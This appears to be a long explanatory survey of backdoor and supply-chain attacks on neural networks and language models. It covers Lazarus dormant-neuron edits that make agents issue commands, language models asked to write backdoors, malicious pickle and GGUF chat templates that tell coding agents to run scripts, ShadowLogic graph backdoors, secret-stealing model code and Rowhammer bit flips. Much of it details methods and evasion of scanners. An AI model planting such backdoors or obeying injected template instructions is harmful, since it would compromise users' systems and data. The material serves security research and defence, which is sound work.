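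**Reversibility.** Restoring a saved copy of the original weights can undo any change, but undoing a small edit takes much less storage. Claude's median edit in the image tests changed 27 weights, so a file with their positions and old values is enough to reverse it. Fine-tuning may change every weight, unless it trains a separate adapter. The storage advantage therefore comes from keeping a change small or separate, not from editing weights directly.

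The same request can produce quite different edits. Ropinski and Kranz repeated tasks on networks trained from different random starts. The choice of network made almost no difference to the scores, but attempts on the same network had a standard deviation of 0.17, on a scale where the best editors averaged about 0.7. In Fan and colleagues' self-editing experiment, the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. Fine-tuning also varies between runs, but a developer can repeat it with the same settings, and Yao's fixed procedure gives the same result every time.

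Several comparisons are still missing. Ropinski and Kranz did not fine-tune their networks on the five or eight images that the editors received. Yao did not test the strongest language models on the faults that his procedure repairs. The gradient-based fixes in WeightBench used information that the editors lacked, so that comparison is not fair. None of these studies compares a language model's edits with fine-tuning under an equal compute budget that counts the language model's own use.

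## Backdoors written into rarely used neurons

Most of the edits described so far repaired a model or gave it a new skill, but a similar edit can plant a backdoor. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers described an attack called Lazarus, which changes a few neurons in a language model so that it writes a fixed sequence of tokens when a trigger appears. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) aimed the attack at agents, which are language models connected to software that acts on what they write.

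The software around an agent picks out a command from the model's text, runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A few tokens can do a lot of harm because a short command can start a much longer program. The extent of the harm depends mainly on what the agent has permission to do.

### From a dormant neuron to a chosen word

A dormant neuron is rarely active on ordinary inputs. Zeng and colleagues test for dormancy by silencing a group of neurons, which means forcing them to output zero, and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities change. If the change is small, an attacker can reuse those neurons with little effect on ordinary answers. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion weights, has more than 12,000 neurons in its last MLP. Silencing 128 carefully chosen ones left its predictions almost unchanged.

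Suppose a neuron computes a number s from the internal vector it receives and has the activation

max(0, s − 3)

An attacker sets the neuron's incoming weights so that s is 5 when the trigger is present and at most 2 otherwise. The activation is then 2 with the trigger and 0 without it. The attacker also sets the outgoing weights so that the neuron adds four times its activation to the score for "blue". If "red" normally scores 6 and "blue" scores 1, the trigger raises "blue" to 1 + 4 × 2 = 9, and the model writes "blue". Without the trigger, the neuron adds nothing and the model writes "red".

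Several such neurons can produce a sequence of words. A second neuron might reach s = 5 only when the trigger is present and the model has just written "blue", and push the output towards "moon". A third might respond to the trigger followed by "blue moon" and push the output towards "rises". Each new word changes the vector that enters the layer, which switches one neuron off and the next one on. After "rises", none of the three neurons matches the input, and the model continues normally.

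The trigger can be far back in the text because attention layers carry information forward from earlier positions. Zeng and colleagues tested whether this information reaches the last MLP in a usable form. In all three models, a simple linear classifier given the vector entering that layer detected whether the trigger was present with over 96% accuracy. No blocks come after the last MLP, so none can cancel an edit made there.

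The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, one neuron per token is enough. The main condition for leaving ordinary answers alone is that each neuron's pattern must be separable from ordinary inputs and from the other steps of the sequence. The proof also limits the side effects. Let κ be the average change in ordinary predictions when the chosen neurons are silenced, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The average shift in probability caused by the finished edit can then be kept to at most

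√(κ/2) + ε

where ε is a margin that can be as small as the attacker likes. If κ is 0.001, the first term is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. This guarantee covers only the ordinary texts that the attacker has checked, and the classifier's accuracy makes the separation condition plausible without proving it.

The activation of neurons in these models approaches zero smoothly, without the sharp cut-off in the example. A little activation therefore remains on ordinary inputs, and strong outgoing weights amplify it. When Zeng and colleagues set Nemotron's weights by formula alone, the average KL divergence on ordinary inputs was 2.82 in one setting. A few hundred steps of gradient descent, applied only to the edited neurons, reduced it to 0.0022.

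Lazarus can therefore work without training, but the refined version, which keeps side effects small, uses some. In tests on Qwen and Nemotron, gradient descent starting from the neurons' original weights still succeeded in about 78% to 98% of cases, so the formula was helpful but not essential. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, the refined version changes only a handful of neurons.

### Success rates and side effects

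Zeng and colleagues recorded agents working on programming and terminal tasks. The trigger was either a sentence added to the user's request or an ordinary word that appeared during the task, such as in a program's output. The target was a harmless command that prints a message. For each recorded text, the researchers checked whether the edited model predicted every token of the command when given the correct preceding tokens.

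The table shows results for triggers that appeared during the task. A recording is either one agent's work on one task or one ordinary question and its answer.

| Model | Neurons changed | Recordings used to fit the edit | Success with trigger | KL divergence on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
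| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

The third model was Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, with seven changed neurons. The backdoor worked in 98.7% of cases when the trigger was in the request and in 100% when it appeared later. Both figures come from the examples used to choose the settings, so they may be too high. Qwen reached 98.2% on examples of that kind but only 83.7% in the final test, which included an agent program not used in fitting the edit.

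The researchers also used more data than the 23 recordings. Before fitting the edit to those 23, they chose Nemotron's seven neurons using 1,608 recordings without the trigger, and they used a separate set to choose the settings. An attacker with only 23 recordings might do worse.

None of the edited models produced the whole command on recorded texts without the trigger. When Nemotron generated its own text, in up to two responses per task, it produced the command in 98.9% of cases with a trigger in the request and in 98.7% with a trigger that appeared later. In the second setting, it also produced the command in 0.14% of cases without the trigger, or about three out of 2,169. At that rate, an agent would issue the command by mistake about 14 times in 10,000 tasks, often enough for someone to notice.

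Things other than the trigger word may also activate the neurons. One trigger word was "django", the name of a web framework, which is much more likely to come up in some projects than in others. Classifiers that Zeng and colleagues trained on text from before the trigger appeared still did better than chance, so part of the success could come from recognising the kind of task.

The researchers compared the original Qwen model with two edited versions on ordinary tasks. On 2025 competition mathematics problems, the original solved 61.7% and the edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On 2026 problems, all three solved between 65% and 66%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the difference of four could be chance. A tester without the original model's scores would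 have no reason to suspect the edited models.

Agent programs also expect commands in different formats, and a command in the wrong format does nothing. To cover several formats with one edit, Zeng and colleagues changed 60 neurons in Qwen. The edited model wrote the whole command correctly in 74.8% and 26.2% of cases for two agent programs whose formats it had been fitted on, and in 40.0% for one whose format was new. Most of the failures in the 26.2% case had the right command but a mistake in the surrounding punctuation. An attacker who doesn't know which agent program the victim uses therefore has to make a larger edit, which works less reliably.

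### Why accounts give different numbers of neurons

The paper's main tests changed seven neurons in Nemotron and Gemma and six in Qwen. The abstract and Microsoft's own summary both give the number as "fewer than ten". ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* gives ten, which matches a separate demonstration described by TechRadar.

In that demonstration, co-author Dimitris Papailiopoulos changed ten neurons in Nemotron and asked the agent to repair a server. The agent worked normally for three turns, but when the server returned a connection error, it issued a command to download and run an outside program. This is closer to a real attack than the tests on recorded texts, but one demonstration doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

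### Access to the weights

The attacker must be able to change the stored weights before someone deploys the model. According to Help Net Security, an attacker could get this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, or by working at the company that develops the model. The attacker does not need to control the victim's agent software or instructions.

Someone without access to a developer's systems can edit a public model and upload the copy. Many people use modified copies of public models, such as compressed or fine-tuned versions. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security, which used a rank-one edit to make GPT-J state a falsehood, then uploaded the edited model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It performed normally on standard benchmarks.

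Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Kevin Kirkwood, a security officer at Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justifies preparation but that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". His colleague Gabrielle Hempel pointed out that hidden functions are an old problem in computer security but matter more when AI systems can run commands and read sensitive information. Both points fit the results. The attack works well in the laboratory, but an attacker would first have to get access, or a victim would have to download the wrong copy.

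### Earlier backdoors without retraining

Backdoors that use rarely activated neurons date back to at least 2018, when Minhui Zou and colleagues proposed PoTrojan, which adds neurons to a trained network without changing its existing weights. The added neurons stay inactive until a rare condition occurs, then make the network give a wrong answer. They also change the network's size, which a comparison with the published design could reveal. Lazarus reuses existing neurons, so the edited file keeps the original layout.

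In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers by changing existing weights, without poisoned data. The backdoors worked in over 96% of cases across four datasets and four types of network.

Other researchers then adapted fact-editing methods such as ROME to plant backdoors in language models. Zeng and colleagues argue that such edits give the attacker less control over the exact wording as the target text gets longer. This matters for commands, which can fail if one character is wrong. Assigning a neuron to each token lets the attacker control the exact wording, but longer commands require more neurons.

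### Claude's part in finding the method

Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.5 with the central idea of Lazarus, which is to edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them. The model came up with it in February 2026 while running in Claude Code, a program that lets it write and run software. They describe the discovery as autonomous, though according to TechRadar, Papailiopoulos had asked Claude to investigate whether someone could put a backdoor in a model without retraining it. Claude then identified the dormant neurons and refined the attack over several experiments.

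The researchers reported the finding to security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere. They then spent months developing the mathematics, testing the attack on other models and working on defences. Claude contributed an early working version of the attack and its main idea, while people supplied the question and much of the later evidence.

### Language models that write backdoors

Claude developed Lazarus by experiment. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether language models could plant a backdoor without running the network. They gave five language models the weights of a trained network and a plain-English description of the backdoor. The models received no examples from the task, could not compute gradients, and got no feedback on their edits.

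There were three networks:

- **A small network that reads handwritten digits.** It should answer "0" whenever a white square of 3 × 3 pixels appears in the lower-right corner.
- **ResNet-18, trained on photographs in ten classes.** It should answer "airplane" when a white square of 4 × 4 pixels appears in the same corner.
- **Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics.** It should answer "Sports" when the word "flag" appears at the end of the article.

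The table shows how often each edited network gave the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. It counts only inputs for which that answer was wrong.

| Editor | Digits | Photographs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 0.88% |
| Kimi-V3 | 100% | 100% | 0.94% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 3.45% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 100% | 1.29% | 0.99% |

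All five editors succeeded with the digit network, and none reduced its 94.99% accuracy on ordinary images. Astra changed six weights, and the others changed between 913 and 8,475. The digit network was probably the easiest case, because handwritten digits rarely reach the corner of the image and so would seldom trigger a detector there by mistake.

Most of the successful edits to the photograph network noticeably lowered its accuracy on ordinary images, which was 91.96% before the edits. Accuracy fell to 90.53% with Astra's edit, 85.83% with Kimi's, 83.54% with Sol's and 69.47% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's edit also made the network label 24.41% of ordinary images of other things as airplanes. A developer would easily notice faults that large. DeepSeek changed the fewest weights of the four successful editors, so changing fewer weights does not necessarily make an edit harder to notice.

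On the language model, only Astra produced the backdoor. It changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total, and ordinary accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. With the other four, the rate of response to the trigger stayed close to the unedited model's 0.94%. Kimi and DeepSeek also reduced ordinary accuracy, to 80.73% and 75.52% respectively. Hy4 changed more than 11 million weights but had almost no effect on accuracy or the response to the trigger.

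These results show what an edit can do, but not how often a request succeeds or how often the editors refuse, because Wang and colleagues did not have complete records of the editing attempts. The triggers were simple and always in the same place. Sol's notes on a Qwen edit suggest using the fixed position of "flag" to recognise it, and an edit that relied on position might miss the word in the middle of an article. The networks only had to choose a label, which is easier than writing an exact command.

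### What direct edits add to poisoned fine-tuning

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on ordinary examples mixed with examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted answer. Gradient descent fits the weights to both. Wang and colleagues did this with the same three networks, and the table compares the results with Astra's edits.

| Network | Method | Success with trigger | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Weights changed |
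|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Poisoned fine-tuning | 99.82% | 95.19% | 214,748 |
| Digits | Astra's edit | 100% | 94.99% | 6 |
| Photographs | Poisoned fine-tuning | 94.58% | 90.67% | 11.2 million |
| Photographs | Astra's edit | 100% | 90.53% | 83,407 |
| News | Poisoned fine-tuning | 100% | 94.02% | 493 million |
| News | Astra's edit | 100% | 94.50% | 119,300 |

Fine-tuning and direct editing both produced working backdoors, and they reduced ordinary accuracy by about the same amount. An attacker who can already fine-tune a model therefore gains little effectiveness by editing its weights directly.

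A direct edit requires write access to the weights. Poisoned fine-tuning can work without it if the attacker can influence the victim's training data, as in the "model parasitic" attack mentioned earlier. Zeng and colleagues also cite work in which poisoned data from the first stage of training gave agents a backdoor that survived later training on clean data. Direct edits are more useful to someone who can reach a finished checkpoint but cannot influence its training, such as an intruder in a storage system.

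Poisoned fine-tuning is already cheap. The security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear reported an experiment that used ten examples and cost under $100. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 11.6 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some consumer graphics cards have. They did not measure how much computing the language models used to write the edits, so the small number of changed weights does not show that editing took less computing than fine-tuning. Lazarus avoids calculating gradients for the whole model, but the attacker still has to run the model on many texts to choose the neurons.

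**Data.** Astra needed no examples for its three edits. Lazarus needed examples with and without the trigger, which the attacker can produce by running the model. Direct editing helps most when the attacker has the weights but no suitable data. This advantage is modest because the alternative, in Paxton-Fear, used ten examples.

Fine-tuning usually changes nearly all the weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a large amount, which makes its edit stand out in a comparison with the original file. Poisoned training can also leave traces in a model's behaviour. Microsoft published research on these traces in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* in February 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), poisoned models tend to reproduce some of their poisoned examples from memory. They also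 respond to approximate versions of the trigger, and their attention layers focus on the trigger in an unusual way.

A direct edit may not leave all of these traces. If a formula sets the weights, there is no poisoned training text for the model to memorise. Lazarus changes only the last MLP, which comes after every attention layer, so the edit doesn't change the model's attention to a given text. A scanner that looked only for memorised examples or unusual attention could therefore miss such a backdoor, even though the edit would be easy to spot in the weights.

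## Malicious code in model files and loading software

Comparing a downloaded model's weights with the developer's copy would expose Lazarus but miss an attack elsewhere in the download. The download may also include code that the user's computer runs, a description of the network's operations and a script that prepares every prompt.

### The parts of a model package

Few packages contain all of the following parts, and some formats combine several of them in one file.

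| Part | What it does | Can it run code on the user's computer? | What an attacker could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the network turns inputs into outputs | Only if the file format allows it, as pickle does | The network's answers, for instance through a backdoor |
| Computation graph | Lists the network's operations and their order | Normally only mathematical operations | The network's answers, through added operations |
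| Python model code | Builds the network and runs it | Yes | Anything the program has permission to do |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into token numbers and back | Normally not | The words the model receives or appears to write |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the text the model reads | Normally not | The instructions in every prompt |

A tokenizer is mostly a long numbered list. Suppose "allow" is token 310 and "deny" is token 542. If an attacker swaps the two entries, the model receives "deny" when the user types "allow", even though its weights are unchanged.

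The chat template is a small script that adds markers showing who is speaking and can add standing instructions, such as a request to answer politely. Someone who controls the template can add another instruction to every prompt without the user seeing it. Like the frame in adversarial reprogramming, this changes the input but leaves the weights the same.

GGUF, a popular format for running language models on a personal computer, can store the template and other instructions in the same file as the weights. Hundreds of thousands of GGUF files are publicly available, according to Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time*. Pillar Security demonstrated poisoned GGUF templates and warned that an attacker can make a model's web page display a clean template.

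A template normally changes only the model's input. JFrog knows of one publicly reported exception. In versions of the loading program llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72, a malicious template could run Python code as soon as the program loaded the model.

### Why opening a pickle can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding Python objects. Some of these instructions make Python call a named function. In a harmless checkpoint, that function might arrange stored numbers into a matrix. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command, and Python will call it while loading the file, before the model is used.

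Scanners look for dangerous function names in pickle files, but they can miss some. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models that the security company ReversingLabs found on the site. Their pickle files were deliberately broken, with the harmful instructions placed before the broken one. Python executes instructions in order, so it ran the attacker's code before reaching the error. The scanner reported the error but not the dangerous functions before it. Judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months.

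Both models opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. But ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than a serious campaign.

Two similar repositories were found in 2026. One was presented as a Qwen2 language model but contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that opened a reverse shell. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it had 108 downloads in three days and that no Hugging Face scanner had flagged it. The other offered adapter files that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers when a program loaded them, according to Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026). The repositories' names included "Testing" and "test", so these may also have been trials. In all these cases, the victim only had to load the file.

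### What safetensors prevents and leaves open

Weights-only formats such as safetensors remove this danger. A safetensors file starts with a list of the matrices it contains, including their shapes and positions, and the rest of the file is the numbers in those matrices. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so a program can read the weights without running code from the file.

The safetensors format does not check whether the weights are the ones the developer released, so a checkpoint with a Lazarus backdoor is still a valid safetensors file. The format also does not protect the other files in the package. In May 2026, a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter model included a Python program that downloaded password-stealing malware to Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports over 200,000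 downloads of the repository, although The Hacker News (2026) reports that the count was probably inflated. The victim had to run the program, so downloading the weights alone was harmless.

Weights can also become harmful when a user converts them. People often quantize weights, which means storing them with fewer digits to save memory. If the smaller format keeps one decimal place, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so an attacker who wants 0.3 in the quantized model can choose any value in that range for the original. By choosing many weights this way, the attacker can make a model that behaves well until a user quantizes it.

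Earlier attacks did not work on GGUF's quantization methods, which are more complex than simple rounding. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, introduced the first attack that does. The harmful behaviour appears only after quantization, so a developer who tested only the full-precision model would miss it, even if every file was in safetensors format.

### ShadowLogic: a backdoor in the computation graph

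ShadowLogic plants a backdoor by adding operations to a model's computation graph. HiddenLayer demonstrated it on models in ONNX, a format that stores the graph with the weights. The existing weights do not change, and the attacker needs no training data.

The first target was ResNet, an image classifier. HiddenLayer added a branch that checks the input image for pure red pixels and outputs 1 if it finds any and 0 if it doesn't. The graph then multiplies this output by a constant and uses the product to shift the final scores.

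For example, suppose the network gives "German shepherd" a score of 9 and "tench", a kind of fish, a score of 1. Let r be the output of the branch, and let the altered graph compute

new tench score = 1 + 100r

If the image has no red pixels, r is 0 and the dog still scores higher than the tench, 9 to 1. Red pixels make r equal to 1, which raises the tench's score to 101 while the dog's stays at 9.

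HiddenLayer published results for eleven photographs, each with and without a red square. The altered network labelled every image containing the square as a tench and classified the other eleven correctly. The original network classified all 22 correctly, so the square alone did not cause the errors.

The trigger can be an object the network already recognises, so the attacker does not have to add anything to the input. Another version of the graph changed ResNet's answer to Pomeranian whenever ResNet recognised a German shepherd. HiddenLayer also altered YOLO, a network that finds objects in video. The altered network stopped reporting a person whenever a cup was in view, so an attacker could trigger the backdoor by carrying a mug past a camera.

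Attacking a language model takes one more step because the model writes one token at a time. After its first pass over the prompt, the model receives only the newest token and a store of values from earlier ones. HiddenLayer's added operations check for the trigger in the first pass and leave a mark in that store, which they also use to keep track of the next word to write. When the prompt to Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini contained "ShadowLogic", the altered graph replaced the model's words with a fixed sentence announcing that the model had been jailbroken. This was untrue, because the added operations had overridden the output without removing any of the model's safety training.

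These were laboratory demonstrations, and HiddenLayer did not report success rates on large test sets. The victim would only have to run the altered file on an input containing the trigger.

HiddenLayer says the backdoor survives fine-tuning but shows no test of this. The claim is plausible if the developer keeps using the altered graph, because fine-tuning adjusts weights and would normally leave the added operations in place. Copying only the weights into a clean version of the network would remove the backdoor. A safetensors file cannot carry the backdoor because the format does not store a graph.

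### Model code that memorises secrets during fine-tuning

ShadowLogic is restricted to a limited set of mathematical operations, but Python model code is not, and many developers run that code without reading it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, Nanjing University, April 2026) examined the 60 most-liked large text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half required users to run code that came with the model.

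A survey found custom model code in more than 45,000 repositories across five sharing sites. None of the sites isolated this code from the rest of the user's computer. Many developers believed that `trust_remote_code`, the setting that permits such code, only gave access to descriptive information about the model.

The Nanjing researchers showed how an attacker could use this trust against companies that fine-tune a model on their own computers to keep private data from leaking. The attacker publishes a model whose code works normally but has extra functions hidden among the standard ones. A company downloads it, fine-tunes it on private data and offers the finished model as an online service. The code needs no internet connection during training, because the data leaks through the finished model.

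The attack has three stages:

1. **Finding secrets.** While the company trains the model, the hidden code looks for text that resembles a password, phone number or other secret.
2. **Memorising them.** The code makes the model practise a private question-and-answer pair for each secret. It also keeps this extra training out of the loss figures that the company watches.
3. **Retrieving them.** Once the service is online, the attacker asks the private questions. Each answer includes a check code, which lets the attacker tell a memorised secret from one the model has made up.

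The researchers tested the attack on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta language model with about 3 billion weights. They inserted invented secrets into three training datasets, where the secrets made up about 0.37% of the tokens. They counted a recovery only if every character of the secret and its check code was correct.

| Training data | Approximate number of secrets | Secrets recovered | Change in score on the intended task |
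|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 170 | 98.38% | −0.96% |
| Medical questions | 400 | 100% | −2.41% |
| Email subject lines | 850 | 99.08% | −2.90% |

An earlier attack that prepares only the model's weights recovered none of the secrets. It depends on a phrase familiar to the model appearing just before the text to be memorised, which seldom happens with a random password. A backdoor based on editing the weights also failed on the programming data, because the attacker would have had to know the secrets in advance. Malicious code does not require this knowledge because it can react to the data when it arrives.

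The attack's success fell sharply once secrets made up more than about 0.67% of the tokens, mainly because the model had to memorise more separate items. Making the secrets longer had a smaller effect. When Li and colleagues switched off the repeated training in a test on the medical data, recovery fell from 99.75% to zero.

The hidden code increased training time by 13.8%, which a company might not notice without an ordinary run for comparison. None of the four security scanners flagged the code. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, reviewed it 20 times and treated the suspicious parts as unusual engineering each time, never as an attack. The researchers concede that an experienced reviewer might recognise the attack.

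The paper's success rates above 98% are supported for only one model, with invented secrets and without DP-SGD, a kind of gradient descent that limits how much the model can learn from any one example and adds random noise. The paper claims similar success with three other models, but the table that should show this has "XX.XX%" in place of results. The abstract also says the attack gets past DP-SGD, but according to the main text, DP-SGD reduced the attack's success to zero. The researchers argue that DP-SGD would also stop a model from learning its intended task, but the figures for that are missing as well.

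This attack is a borderline case of parasitic code because the victim's own training run changes the weights. The hidden code diverts gradient descent, whereas the weight edits in earlier sections replace it. The victim must run the supplied code, fine-tune the model on sensitive data and then let the attacker query it. Deleting the code after training would not help, because the secrets are already in the weights. The researchers tested the method in a laboratory and report no criminal use of it.

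### The GGUF campaign of November 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported a real attack on 27 November 2026 that used model files to distribute Windows malware. Düzgün, a security researcher, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) adds that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. About one in 45,000 of those was therefore malicious.

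The five came from two accounts that used different methods, and only two of the repositories hid malware inside the model file. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives the figures for each:

| Account | Repositories | Downloads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Malware after the weights, and a template that made the model show a command for running it |
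| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that told coding agents to download and run a script |

Mir2k's models were "uncensored" versions, which people seek out because they refuse fewer requests. Mir2k had attached an 11.47-megabyte Windows program, called ollie, to the end of each file. A loading program finds each matrix of weights by its listed position and never reads past the last one, so the models loaded and answered normally. Ollie did nothing by itself because no part of the loading software would start it.

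On 26 November, Mir2k changed the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command for PowerShell, a Windows tool that runs typed commands. The command would extract ollie from the model file and start it. According to an iXBT report on the campaign, chatting with the model did not infect the computer unless the user ran the command.

Ollie could then record keystrokes, take screenshots, watch through the webcam and steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave. It also looked for cryptocurrency wallets, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

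People who downloaded the files before 26 November had the malware but not the template with the instructions for starting it. A user who checked an early copy by chatting with it would have seen nothing wrong, and the update could still have made a later copy dangerous. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, by the Hong Kong journalist 黃, describes the early files as completely clean, which conflicts with ThreatRoundup's account and with Düzgün's description of malware planted first and armed later.

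When a user typed "What is", the templates in the three timdedid repositories gave any coding agent with command-line access an instruction to download and run a script. The repositories themselves contained no malware, and Düzgün could not establish what the script did. If the agent could run commands without asking for approval, the script could run without the victim doing anything beyond asking an ordinary question.

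As in Lazarus, a trigger in the conversation leads an agent to run the attacker's command. The template attack is far simpler, since an attacker can write it in plain language and needs no knowledge of neurons. It is also easier to find, because anyone who opens the template can read the instruction.

The phrase "2400+ Victims" in the title of Düzgün's report is too strong, because the figure counts downloads rather than infections. One person may download a file several times, and many of the copies may date from before the template change. By 29 November, when Hugging Face had removed all five repositories, the download count had reached 2,807, according to 黃. None of these figures measures how many people or agents ran the commands.

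Neither method depended on changing the weights. Düzgün's tool for cleaning infected GGUF files keeps the weights as they are and removes the rest. Ollie was ordinary malware stored in a model file. Only the templates behaved like parasitic code, because they used the model's own ability to write and follow instructions.

### EvilModel: malware stored inside the weights

Researchers had hidden malware in model files years earlier, including in the weights themselves. In *EvilModel 2.0*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) replaced the last two bytes of weights with pieces of a program. A typical weight takes up four bytes, and the first two largely determine its value, so the replacement hardly changes it. In one of their examples, a weight of −0.01176 stays between −0.01172 and −0.01178 whatever the new bytes are.

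Replacing two of the four bytes in each parameter with malware can fill up to half of a model file. Researchers reached 48.52% without reducing the networks' accuracy. They built 550 test models from ten networks and 19 pieces of malware.

EvilModel hides malware in a network by changing many weights very slightly, and is designed to leave the network's answers unchanged. The malware is harmless until another program extracts the pieces, reassembles them and runs them. Lazarus instead changes a few neurons a lot so that the network itself gives a different answer, and it needs no hidden program. A safetensors file can hold either kind of change, because both consist only of numbers.

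## Changing weights in memory while the model runs

EvilModel and Lazarus alter a model's file. Once the loading program has copied the weights into the computer's working memory, the running model uses that copy instead of the file. Changing the copy therefore does not affect the file or its signature. A program with enough access can change the copy, and so can a fault in the memory hardware, which an attacker can sometimes cause without permission to write to that memory.

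### Overwriting weights with software

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Costales, Mao and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to put a backdoor into a neural network while it is running. The attacker needs administrator rights on the victim's computer and must know the network's design and weights, perhaps from another copy of the same product.

The attacker first prepares poisoned fine-tuning examples on their own computer, finds the weights with the largest gradients on those examples, and trains only those weights. Malware on the victim's computer then finds the model's weights in memory and overwrites the selected ones with the trained values. The attack therefore uses gradient descent, but only on the attacker's computer.

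Changing only a few weights keeps the attack small, while sending a complete replacement network could alert software that monitors network traffic. The largest of the four test networks had 45.9 million weights and took up 183.5 megabytes. Costales and colleagues report that a few small patches were enough. They counted a patch as effective if it worked on over 90% of inputs with the trigger and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by no more than five percentage points. One of the networks detected malicious PDF files, and its backdoor was meant to let through malicious files with a particular author-field length and number of images.

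An attacker with administrator rights can already do almost anything on a computer, so the main benefit of changing the weights is concealment. Investigators can usually work out what a malicious program does by reading its instructions, but they may not be able to tell what a handful of changed weights is for. Making the memory read-only should block the simplest version of the attack. But the memory must be writable while the weights load, and code running inside the model's process can remove the protection.

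Two years later, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, by Qi, Xie and colleagues, presented an attack that no longer required knowing the weights. Their subnet replacement attack requires only the network's architecture, a few ordinary images and permission to write to the model's file or memory. The attacker trains a very narrow network that outputs about 0 on ordinary images and a large number, such as 20, when an image contains the trigger. The attacker then overwrites an equally narrow part of the victim's network with it, sets the connections between it and the remaining neurons to zero, and links its output to the score for the chosen class. When the trigger appears, the large output raises that score above the others.

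The replaced part made up less than 0.05% of VGG-16, an image classifier. The backdoor worked every time on CIFAR-10 and reduced ordinary accuracy by only 0.02%. On ImageNet, it worked in over 99% of cases and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Qi and colleagues also made the backdoor respond to real objects in front of a camera, though only in the laboratory.

In WeightCode, edits copied between separately trained networks failed because they relied on particular neurons in the original host. Subnet replacement avoids this problem by installing its own detector and disconnecting it from the host's neurons. The same weights can therefore work in any network with the same architecture, and Qi and colleagues warn that a computer virus could carry them between machines.

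### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Computers store a weight as a row of bits, each either 0 or 1. A common format uses 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The value is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f)

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent read as a whole number and f is the fraction, which is at least 0 and less than 1. For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 (01111110 in binary) and f is 0. The table shows what happens when one of its bits changes.

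| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First bit of the fraction | 0.75 |
| Last bit of the exponent | 1 |
| First bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the sign bit makes the weight count against an answer as strongly as it previously counted for it. If the neuron's input is 10, its contribution changes from 5 to −5. Flipping the first exponent bit makes the weight so large that it overwhelms everything else the layer computes. Quantized weights stored as eight-bit whole numbers have no exponent, so a flip can't enlarge them nearly as much.

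### Rowhammer and the one-bit backdoor

The usual way to flip a bit without write permission is Rowhammer, which exploits a weakness in ordinary computer memory. This memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells sit in closely packed rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it, typically every 64 milliseconds. A program that repeatedly accesses one row disturbs the neighbouring rows, where a cell may lose enough charge before the next refresh to flip its bit. The program only has to access its own memory, but the flipped bit may belong to another program.

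*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor by using Rowhammer to flip a single bit. OneFlip searches the network's last layer for a positive weight below 1 that would rise above 1 if one bit of its exponent were flipped. It then uses gradient descent to design a faint image pattern that makes the neuron feeding that weight unusually active.

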